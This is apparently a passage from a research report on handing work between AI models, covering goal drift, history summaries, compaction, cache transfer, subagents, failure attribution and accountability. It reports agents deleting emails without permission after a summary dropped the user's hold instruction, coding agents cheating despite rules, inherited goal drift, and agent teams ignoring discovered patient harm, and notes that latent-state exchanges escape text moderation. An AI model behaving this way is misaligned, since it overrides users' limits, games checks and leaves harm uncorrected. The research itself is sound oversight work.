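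A model can inherit a goal as well as a working style. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market, while messages in the simulation pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. On their own, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. The team then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had given in to the pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason first, usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the team's tests.

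A model's own history can influence it in the same way. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a single model worked towards profit for 15 steps before the team told it to pursue low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A handoff differs in that the second model may continue a pattern it would never have started by itself.

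### Passing on less of the history

An operator can limit this influence by passing on less. Choi and colleagues compared three options: the full history, the history without the first model's reasoning, and a summary of each session alongside the user's original request. These are the average percentages of later sessions completed successfully across the three tasks:

| Switch | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
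|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Small Qwen to DeepSeek | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to small Qwen | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries worked best when a stronger model took over, although that model still did worse than if it had handled every session itself. When a weaker model took over, the full history worked far better than a summary. Both kinds of editing reduced copying whichever model took over, so they also removed habits worth keeping. Given a summary of the stronger model's work, the weaker one went back to short searches. It may also have missed facts in the discarded reasoning, and the scores don't separate the two losses.

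A summary doesn't filter out all of the first model's habits. When the large Qwen model took over from the small one, its shift towards the small model's short searches fell from 0.85 with the full history to 0.46 with a summary. Its shift towards leaving without a purchase fell only from 0.80 to 0.64.

Coding agents show a similar asymmetry. In the handoff comparison described earlier, Ganz and colleagues switched between a small and a large model and measured how much of the quality gap between them the pair closed.

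| Share of the quality gap closed | Full record | Summary by the outgoing model | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Claude to large Claude | 47% | 60% | 64% |
| Small GPT to large GPT | 36% | 40% | 84% |
| Large Claude to small Claude | 50% | 56% | 28% |
| Large GPT to small GPT | 79% | 72% | 53% |

For the Claude pair, having the large model continue from the small model's full record cost $1.61 per job and solved 69% of jobs. Discarding the small model's work and starting again with the large model cost $0.90 per job, including the discarded work, and solved 79%.

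In Ganz and colleagues' full-record condition, the incoming model received no notice that it was continuing another model's work. The summaries in both studies, however, introduced the earlier work as that of a previous agent or assistant. This difference complicates both studies, because some of the benefit of a summary may come from that notice, which an operator could easily add to a full history.

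Anthropic's rules for its newest models don't follow the pattern in these results. Anthropic lets Claude Fable 5.2 receive other models' reasoning but doesn't pass Fable 5.2's reasoning on to them. Under a related rule in Anthropic's *migration guide*, Fable 5.1's reasoning carries over only to the same model or a newer one. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, removing a strong model's reasoning before a weak one took over cut the average score by almost half or more. Claude models may respond differently, and Anthropic may have reasons for the rule other than performance.

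### Why DASH needs to know who wrote what

When control goes back and forth between the models, the history contains work by both, and neither keeping it in full nor summarizing it suits every part. Choi and colleagues' method, DASH (Direction- and Authorship-aware Summarization of History), treats each part according to which model wrote it.

Take a trip planned over eight sessions, with the small model handling sessions 1 and 2, the large one 3 and 4, the small one 5 and 6, and the large one 7 and 8:

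1. After session 2, DASH summarises the small model's two sessions for the large model.
2. After session 4, it passes everything to the small model unchanged: the two summaries and the full text of sessions 3 and 4.
3. After session 6, it summarises sessions 5 and 6 for the large model but keeps sessions 3 and 4 in full.

A simpler version, DiSH, ignores authorship and would also summarise sessions 3 and 4 at the last step. Choi and colleagues tested DASH and DiSH on shopping and travel with four pairs of models, starting with either the weaker or the stronger model. DASH beat the full history in all 16 combinations, by 0.6 to 18.6 points. It beat DiSH in 11, tied in one and did slightly worse in four. They ran each combination once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

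DASH can't work without an authorship record, which would also help an auditor. Keeping one improves the product, so operators have a practical reason to do it. The record needs only one entry per session, far less than a log of every token. But a session that a fallback had split between two models would fit neither rule. DASH also assumes the operator knows which model is stronger, and the physics result shows that a stronger model can sometimes learn from a weaker one's example.

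### What a summary hides

A summary can leave out rules as well as bad habits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary and prompted the agent to continue. The agent deleted nothing before that point in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

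The same model worked before and after the summary here, so there was no handoff between models. But a handoff by summary uses the same operation as compaction, in which agents routinely summarise long histories to save space. In such a handoff, the second model has even less chance of recovering the rule, because it never saw the original.

Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied real programming sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that summaries kept 81% of what users had asked for. Wang and colleagues mostly used open models and inserted the instructions into long, unrelated histories, where they were easy to overlook. Many of the instructions in the real sessions described what to build, and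 summaries dropped only 6% of those. They dropped 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent should do or touch, so the 81% average overstates how well summaries keep the instructions that matter most for safety.

Some models leave much more out of their summaries than others. Salle and colleagues gave programming agents three rules against cheating and counted how many were missing from each summary. The average was 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Losses also build up, because each summary draws on the one before. Across the models, the first summary left out about 0.9 rules and the tenth 1.9. The missing rules don't explain the cheating the team observed, which began before the first summary.

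A third model can write the summary used in a handoff. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the large Qwen model wrote all the handoff summaries, even when DeepSeek took over from the small Qwen model. In that case, the large Qwen model's summary determined what information DeepSeek received about the small one, but a log that names only one model per reply would omit the large Qwen model.

One remedy is to extract the rules from the conversation, store them separately and attach them to the finished summary. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the rules this way. *Governance Decay* (2026) proposes a similar remedy called "constraint pinning".

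Even a summary that keeps every rule removes evidence. An auditor may want to see the first model's abandoned plans or its reasons for ignoring a warning, which a good handoff summary leaves out. The operator can preserve this evidence by archiving the original where the second model can't read it. Ganz and colleagues' software did this by saving the removed record to a file for audit. Salle and colleagues instead let the agent open the archive. On a test of reproducing research papers, this made little difference to two models and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. In a handoff, limiting the archive to auditors also avoids exposing the second model to the first model's habits again.

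The archive has to include both the original messages, which show what the first model did, and the summary, which shows what the second model received about it. Developers can't always read the summary. OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward and is not meant for people to interpret. A developer who saved every message would know what went into that item but not whether it kept an instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to".

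### Internal state that no transcript shows

In all these cases, the second model at least reads text. Before it can continue, it normally has to process the whole conversation to build its own KV cache (the stored calculations described earlier), which takes time when the conversation is long. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that skips this step by translating the first model's cache into the format the second model expects.

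The translation is mostly a set of weighted sums. For each part of the second model's cache, the method takes the most informative layers of the first model's cache, X, and computes

estimated cache = X × W + b.

The team found the weights W and the constants b by running both models on the same 500 texts and fitting the formula to the two sets of caches. Some of the stored numbers encode each token's position in the text, so the method removes that information before the calculation and restores it afterwards. Translating the cache for a conversation of about 32,000 tokens from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to a 32-billion-parameter one took 0.28 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for rereading the text.

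The method has worked only between models of the same family, and not always there. On four pairs, the second model kept 73% to 98% of its normal accuracy, averaged over five tests, but on two others it kept only 42% to 44%. Results could also vary widely between tests for the same pair. When a Llama model with 70 billion parameters worked from the cache of one with 8 billion, it kept 94% of its accuracy at choosing plausible endings for everyday scenes but only 18% on school mathematics. A more complex translation made the method work for the two failed pairs on the everyday scenes, the only test for which Heo and colleagues report it.

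The transcript is the same whether the second model read the conversation or received a translated cache. If a translation error gave the user a wrong answer, an auditor could still get a sensible one by feeding the saved text to the second model. Reproducing the original answer would require the first model's cache, or the means to rebuild it, and the exact weights used that day. In conversations that alternated between the two Qwen models, accuracy drifted over ten turns by about a third of a point per turn in the worse direction. Those tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether caution or a tendency to refuse survives the translation.

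A model can follow a cache even when the cache's contents are wrong. Cheng and colleagues also gave the receiving model a cache that belonged to a different question. About 64% of its answers then matched what the wrong cache implied, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache contained nothing relevant. An operator can swap caches in this way to measure a cache's influence without being able to read it. If the answers change to match the new cache, its contents are influencing them. The test needs access to the running system and many repetitions, so it can't show what happened in one past conversation.

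Ordinary safety tools are of limited use here because they check text. *LatBridge* (2026), which is about replacing a model in a system whose agents exchange internal states, warns that these messages may be hard to inspect with text-only moderation and recommends reassessing safety after each replacement. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a common compromise in which agents exchange internal states but use ordinary language wherever people need to oversee the result. People can then read the final answer but not the exchange that led to it.

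### What "written by model B" leaves out

Suppose a travel service uses a small model for the first four sessions of a group booking and a large one for the fifth. The large model books a hotel that is over budget. The log correctly lists the large model as the author of the fifth reply, and the operator wants to know what to fix.

The likely cause of the large model's mistake depends on what it received, which the label doesn't show. If it got the full history, it may have picked up the small model's habit of ignoring the budget, and a summary might have prevented the mistake. If it got a summary, the budget limit may have been left out, and the operator should store such limits separately. If it got a translated cache, it may never have processed the words that stated the limit, and the simplest fix is to let it read the conversation. It may also have had everything it needed and made the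 mistake on its own.

A more useful record would also include who wrote each earlier part, what form the history took, which model wrote any summary, and whether internal state passed along with the text. Even then, the operator could only estimate how much the small model contributed. Khraishi and colleagues' comparison requires a second run in which the large model handles all five sessions, but the large model would probably plan the first four differently and might never face the same choice of hotel. Repeating such runs over many bookings would show how often a handoff leads to overspending, but not whether it did so for this group.

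## Whole-task handoff between agents and the search for the step that failed

When one agent, called the orchestrator, delegates a whole task to another, it writes a task description and usually sees only the answer. The second agent may take dozens of steps to reach that answer, and the orchestrator then builds on it, so a mistake may surface long after the step that caused it.

### What a subagent receives and returns

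Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains how delegation works in the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. By default, a subagent starts a new conversation, and the orchestrator passes it only the text of the request.

| The subagent gets | The subagent does not get |
|---|---|
| The task description that the orchestrator wrote | The orchestrator's conversation with the user |
| Its own standing instructions | The orchestrator's standing instructions |
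| The project's shared instruction file | The results of tools that the orchestrator has used |
| Descriptions of the tools it may use | Extra skill files, unless the developer lists them |

Only the subagent's final message returns to the orchestrator, which may summarise it again for the user. So models reword the material three times. The orchestrator turns the user's wishes into a task description, the subagent turns its work into a final message, and the orchestrator turns that message into an answer. A subagent can also start its own subagents, and each extra level adds two rewordings.

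The exception is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. In recent versions, Claude can start a fork without the developer configuring anything. An auditor who wants to know whether a subagent had a particular fact therefore has to check whether it was a fork.

Other toolkits have different defaults. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, an agent that takes over a conversation sees the entire history unless the developer sets a filter, according to *Handoffs*. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends calling a specialist as a tool, rather than handing over the conversation, when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

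### A correct label on a list of flights

Suppose a traveller tells an assistant, "I have to be in Oslo by 6 pm on Friday for a wedding, and I'd like a cheap flight." The assistant asks a subagent to find the three cheapest flights from Madrid to Oslo on Friday. The subagent makes 14 searches. One airline's website fails to load, so the subagent leaves that airline out. It also drops a cheap flight because the connection looks tight. It returns three flights that all land after 8 pm.

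The operator's log might list the subagent, the model it ran on, its 14 searches and its final message. Every label is correct, but the operator can't tell from the log why the traveller got three useless flights. The operator could compare the conversation with the task description and see that the assistant left out the 6 pm deadline. But the missing airline and the rejected connection appear only in the subagent's transcript.

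The Claude Agent SDK does save that transcript, in a separate file that Anthropic says persists independently of the main conversation. Pearce's *Inside the subagent trace file* notes that the main record has a count of tool uses and the final summary but not the individual steps. Developers can also watch a subagent's messages as they arrive, because each message carries an identifier for the request that started the subagent. But most of the sample programs in Anthropic's guide print only the final result, so a developer who copied one and saved only its printed output would lose the searches.

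When one agent delegates a whole task to another, it is easy to record which agent did the work but much harder to see how it was done. Token-level routing has the reverse problem, because the user sees all the text but not which model wrote each word.

### Two definitions of the step that failed

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a multi-agent system to fail. It is meant to help developers repair the system, not to assign moral or legal responsibility. Researchers disagree about which step counts as the cause.

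Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use a counterfactual definition. Let τ be a failed run, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps adjust to the correction. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0,

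that is, if correcting it would have turned failure into success. When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

Under this rule, if a later agent misses a mistake it had the job of catching, the cause of the failure is the step where it missed the mistake, not the step where the mistake was made.

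The two definitions can name different agents. Suppose that this time the orchestrator does pass on the deadline, and three other agents find, check and book the flight:

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for a flight that lands in Oslo before 6 pm |
| 2 | Flight agent | Misreads the timetable and proposes a flight that lands at 7.10 pm, giving the time as 5.10 pm |
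| 3 | Checking agent | Should compare the proposal with the timetable, but approves it without looking |
| 4 | Booking agent | Buys the approved ticket, which is non-refundable, without access to the timetable |

Correcting either step 2 or step 3 would have saved the trip. Under the counterfactual definition, the failure is attributed to the earlier step, and so to the flight agent. But after step 2 the checking agent could still have caught the mistake. Failure became inevitable only at step 3, because the booking agent could not have noticed the wrong time. Under the inevitability definition, the failure is therefore attributed to the checking agent.

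The counterfactual definition never gives a later step than the inevitability definition. Success is still possible just before the step that makes failure inevitable, so some other action at that step would have led to success. That step is therefore a decisive error, and the earliest decisive error is that step or one before it.

A developer can use the counterfactual definition to find where the error came in and the inevitability definition to find which safeguard let it through. Without the checking agent, the flight agent would be the cause under both definitions. Adding a checker to a system can therefore change which agent is recorded as the cause, even though the original mistake is the same.

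Both definitions are less precise than their formulas. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the steps after the correction are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this includes repairing unrelated later mistakes, even a harmless slip at the start would count as decisive. The inevitability definition depends on which continuations count as feasible. A language model's output is partly random, so the booking agent might conceivably have asked about the arrival time. If that counts as feasible, failure became inevitable only with the payment. Chen and colleagues handle such cases by considering which agent was responsible for catching the error.

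*LongRCA Bench* (2026) lists further variants, including one test collection that also marks the first observable sign of an error. In the example, that sign might be the booking confirmation at step 4, which shows an arrival time of 7.10 pm. A report that an agent "caused" a failure is therefore hard to use if the reader doesn't know how "caused" was defined.

### Who&When, the first test

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures in a data set called Who&When. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled for each task, with logs of at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with a fixed team of five agents and logs of up to 130 steps. The tasks were real-world questions that needed web searches, files or calculations.

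Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion.

The team then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judge the same logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method it read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered a mistake. In binary search it chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake, then half of that, and so on down to a single step. These are the averages over both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

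| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge find the agent at fault, probably because it could compare how all the agents behaved. But that method did worse than chance at finding the step that failed, and the best result for steps was less than three points above chance.

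### The best results of 2026

By late 2026, the best method found the right agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the right step in 50.0%. It combines an existing judging method with DuoTrace, a filter that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. DuoTrace is a small model trained on successful runs, and it picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run. The judge then reads only those steps, the steps that called them and the steps they called. The method found the right step in 58.7% of the short logs and 31.0% of those from Magentic-One.

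*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, EMFA, that works backwards from the wrong answer. It reconstructs how the error spread, selects up to four candidate steps, and has the judge assess whether correcting each one would have rescued the run. The judge was again GPT-4o, and it never saw the correct answers. EMFA found 50.0% of the steps in the short logs and 32.8% in the Magentic-One logs, compared with 15.9% and 5.2% when the same model read each log whole. Better methods can therefore account for most of the progress since 2025, without a better judge. However, EMFA includes explicit rules for dividing blame, for instance between an agent that writes a plan and one that carries it out, and these may fit the judgments of the people who labelled this data set better than they fit failures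 elsewhere.

The search has also become faster. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that takes 0.61 seconds for each of the short logs, so an operator could run it on every failure.

Other 2026 results use different failures or richer logs:

| Study | Failures | Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | Agents' outputs; correct answer in half the tests | 53.5% | 14.2% |
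| Liao and colleagues | Who&When | Agents' outputs | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | Who&When | Agents' outputs, filtered | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 others | Inputs, outputs, correct answer and the ability to rerun steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | Full text of each step; a model trained for the job | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The figures for Liao and colleagues weight the two subsets by size, while the 2025 figures weight them equally. Weighting the 2025 figures by size would raise the step score to about 16.5%, which hardly changes the comparison.

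*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, but on a data set where the simple all-at-once method already found 20.5% of the failed steps, so part of its lead may reflect easier cases. Even scores on Who&When are not always comparable. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that some researchers use all 184 logs and count an answer only if both the agent and the step are right, while its own ranking uses the 126 short logs and scores only the step.

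### Why the step is harder to find than the agent

An agent usually acts several times in a run, so a judge can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) calls agent accuracy "strictly coarser" for this reason. In the Magentic-One logs, a random guess picks the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4%.

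Later steps also look wrong when they rely on an earlier error. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) treats all the affected steps as related to the failure and defines the decisive error as the first of them. A judge has to distinguish the agent that introduced the error from those that passed it on. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), agents looked for the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer.

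BLADE examines such handoffs by estimating which earlier steps each decision relied on, then checking whether the receiving agent used the information from those steps faithfully. Knowing only which steps were connected gave mixed results, but adding the checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs where Guo and colleagues tested them. On three of those sets, checking 13% to 23% of the handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them.

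The decisive step is also harder to find when it comes early in a run or when the log is long. In Chen and colleagues' Magentic-One runs, judges found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. A poor plan may cause no visible trouble until much later. In the 2025 tests, all three methods scored close to zero at finding the step in the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

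An approximate answer may still save a developer time. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases. All three methods correctly identified the agent that was most often at fault across the set. So these methods can help a developer find which part of a system needs work, even when they can't reliably provide the explanation of a particular failure that an accident investigator needs.

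Missing information makes it harder to identify the agent responsible for a failure, and harder still to identify the step that failed. Chen and colleagues recorded everything each agent received as well as what it produced. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the share of failures traced to the correct agent fell from 66% to 54%, and the share traced to the correct step fell proportionally more, from 30% to 17%. An agent's role is often clear from its outputs, but whether a particular decision was a mistake depends on what the agent knew at the time. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers couldn't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

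Delegation can leave a judge with even less evidence. If the operator keeps only the main conversation, the record doesn't include the search that went wrong, and a judge can at most name the flight agent.

Experts also find it harder to identify the step that failed than the agent responsible. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

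### When every agent leaves the problem to the others

Some failures have no single bad step, because every agent does its own part and nobody checks the whole. Psychologists who studied why bystanders fail to help in emergencies call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, measured it in teams of Claude models. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so differences between models can't explain the results.

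In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27, which brings the average cost to at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

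A single agent chose safety more often than a team of one project manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read every agent's transcript and answer these questions:

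1. Did any agent test the finished program on real patient data?
2. Did any agent discover that it was missing sepsis cases?
3. If so, did an agent try to fix the problem, leave it to someone else, or argue that it didn't need fixing?

An agent that discovered the harm and did none of these things counted as ignoring it. The model had to support each "yes" with a quotation from the transcript. This was a useful safeguard because the model already had information about how the program had performed.

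The researchers then compared runs in which agents had behaved alike. Across all five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than a team of agents did. Among runs that matched on testing, the difference was 18.4 points. Matching on discovery as well reduced it to 16.8, and matching on attempts at a fix reduced it to 3.9. These three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. This is strong evidence that they caused it, but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them.

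The same analysis shows how changes to the team worked:

| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

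The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The project manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Naming a safety lead hardly affected whether anyone tested the program, and seems to have helped by making each programmer more cautious. It worked much better than telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, which did not reliably help. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help either, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems.

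Catching more sepsis cases in this test also meant treating more people who didn't have it, so a higher score reflects a more cautious choice, not necessarily a better program.

Failure attribution works poorly for this kind of failure. Any of the nine agents could have called for a test of the finished program, so many steps qualify under the counterfactual definition, and choosing the earliest is more or less arbitrary. Under the inevitability definition, the responsible agent is whichever one had the last chance to act. Both definitions also assume that agents take turns, but these agents could work at the same time.

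Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap between single agents and teams in the second task, building a program that recommends news articles. A single agent's program scored 12.4 points higher than a team's on avoiding misinformation, but testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 16% of that difference. Agents in the ordinary teams discovered the harm in 7% of runs, compared with 27% in the sepsis task. Naming a safety lead gained only 1.5 points by itself, while adding the specification brought the gain to 8.5. In a third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, teams running on Opus 4.1 with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent.

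A model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on another. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news task.

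## Who is responsible for a mixed output

Finding the step that failed helps a developer repair a system. A patient who fell ill after following bad advice wants to know who has to answer for it. Suppose the reply in the medicine example came out as "Do take this with alcohol." Someone who asks who is responsible may mean any of these:

- Authorship: which model produced the word "take"?
- Causation: whose behaviour made the difference between "take" and "not"?
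- Accountability: which person or organisation has to explain the result, prevent a repeat or pay for the harm?

A model can be the author or the cause of a mixed output, but for now it cannot be accountable for it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) compares 16 sets of ethical guidelines and notes that such guidelines normally assume only people can be accountable. The paper divides accountability into a forward-looking side, making sure that someone identifiable is in charge, and a backward-looking side, identifying and sanctioning wrongdoing.

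### The same sentence produced in four ways

Assume that the large model, working alone, would have written "not", except under exact verification, where the system draws words at random.

| Arrangement | Who wrote "take" | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, with a small model so confident that the router leaves the token to it | Small model | The small model's error and the router's decision |
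| Blending by equal average | No single model | The small model's strong preference for "take" |
| Exact verification of a drafted "take" | Draft model | The target model's probabilities, which set the risk at 40% whatever the draft |
| Whole reply from the small model | Small model | The small model's error and the router's decision |

If one company runs the whole service, that company is accountable in every row, because it chose the models, set the router's threshold and offered the result to patients.

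A record of which model wrote each part of the output is a poor guide to what caused it here. The router writes nothing, so it never appears in that record, yet its decision mattered in two of the four cases. Under exact verification, the draft model can affect which patients get the dangerous advice but not how likely that advice is, so its causal role depends on whether the question is about this one reply or about the risk of such replies.

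### When a counterfactual test names both models, or neither

The simplest test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. Lawyers call it the but-for test. For a token blended by equal average, one way to apply it is to remove one model and let the other pick its most likely word:

| Small model | Large model | Blend writes | Large model alone | Small model alone | Test names |
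|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take 0.7, not 0.3 | take 0.4, not 0.6 | take (0.55) | not | take | Small model |
| take 0.9, not 0.1 | take 0.9, not 0.1 | take (0.9) | take | take | Neither |
| not 0.5, take 0.4, avoid 0.1 | avoid 0.5, take 0.4, not 0.1 | take (0.4) | avoid | not | Both |

In the last row, each model would have given safe advice by itself. Their first choices were different safe words, and "take" was selected because it was the second choice of both. Safety tests of either model alone would have missed the problem.

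The result also depends on what replaces the model. In the first row, removing the large model doesn't change the output. But if the large model had given "take" a probability below 0.3 instead of 0.4, the average would have fallen below one half and the blend would have written "not". So by this test, the large model is responsible if we compare it with a better model, but not if we compare it with no model. An investigator has to choose the comparison first, based on what each model was supposed to do.

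Philosophers call the case in the middle row overdetermination, because each contributor would have been enough on its own. If a test identifies neither as a cause, it seems to clear both of responsibility. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) quotes the view that clearing both is "a morally intolerable result", unless some general principle separates responsibility from causation.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, deals with such cases. A set of facts X = x causes an outcome φ if it meets three conditions. The facts and the outcome must both have occurred. Changing X to some other value x′, while some other facts W stay as they really were, must prevent the outcome:

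[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where ← means "set to" and ¬ means "not". And no smaller part of X may be enough to do this.

If we replace one model in the middle row with the better one from the first row, which gives "take" 0.4, the average for "take" is 0.65 and the blend still writes "take". If we replace both, the average falls to 0.4 and the blend writes "not". The two models' preferences together are therefore the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often only parts of causes under this definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) summarises other accounts, which count as a cause any necessary member of a set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Each model is a cause on those accounts too.

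With more models, a contributor may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the output. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes this as one of the key difficulties in the field. If five models decide by majority vote and four choose "take", no single vote was necessary or sufficient. Changing any two of the four would have reversed the result, so each is again part of a cause under Halpern's definition.

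Suppose a small model writes "take" with high confidence, so the router doesn't call the large model. Had its confidence been low, the large model would have run and also written "take". Under the but-for test, the small model is not a cause, because the sentence would have been the same without it, yet the large model never ran. This is preemption, in which two routes are each sufficient but only one operates. Halpern's definition allows an investigator to hold fixed the fact that the large model did not write the word. Without the small model's "take", the word would then be missing, so the small model, not the large one, is the cause.

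Overdetermination and preemption therefore show a weakness in the but-for test. They don't show that nobody caused the harm.

### Does finer handoff dissolve responsibility?

The more finely models share a reply, the more it can seem that nobody is left to answer for it:

1. Holding someone responsible for an output requires an identifiable contributor.
2. Mixing models token by token leaves no identifiable contributor.
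3. So nobody can hold anyone responsible for such an output.

This is a new version of the problem of many hands, which Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author of the paper on handoff and ethics mentioned at the start, applied to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes Nissenbaum's explanation that it may be unclear whom to blame because the "most salient and immediate causal antecedents" of a mishap often lie somewhere other than where people made the decisions. In token routing, the most visible cause is a word from a small model, but the decision may have been an engineer's choice of threshold months earlier. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) explains that Nissenbaum found the problem at four levels, which can operate together. For example, no single person in a company is responsible for every development decision.

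The argument depends on a double meaning of "contributor", and one of its premises fails under either meaning. If a contributor is a model, token-level mixing may well hide it, but nobody was going to hold a model responsible anyway. If a contributor is a person or an organisation, token-level mixing doesn't hide the company that combined the models and sells the service.

Contributors to a mixed output can be identified even when they are models. Under exact verification, the target model is in effect the author. When models are routed or blended, the operator can record what each one contributed. If the operator decided not to keep a record, the contributors are unknown because of that decision, and the operator can be held responsible for it.

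Even a perfect record of authorship doesn't settle causation, especially in a reply with 200 handoffs, but token-level handoff can make causation easier to test. An investigator who has the text and the models can run the large model on the single word "Do" and see at once how likely "not" was. Testing whether a different subagent would have found a better flight means repeating dozens of steps, possibly on websites that have changed since.

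The premise that responsibility requires an identifiable contributor is plausible for blame and punishment but much weaker for compensation. A restaurant that serves spoiled soup owes the guest compensation even if nobody can work out which cook left the cream unrefrigerated, but it would be unfair to punish a cook without evidence of what that cook did.

Companies can reduce the difficulty by assigning responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a rule that requires model providers following the code to say who handles each of four jobs in managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If one of those people is also in charge of the router's threshold, an investigator has someone to ask about it.

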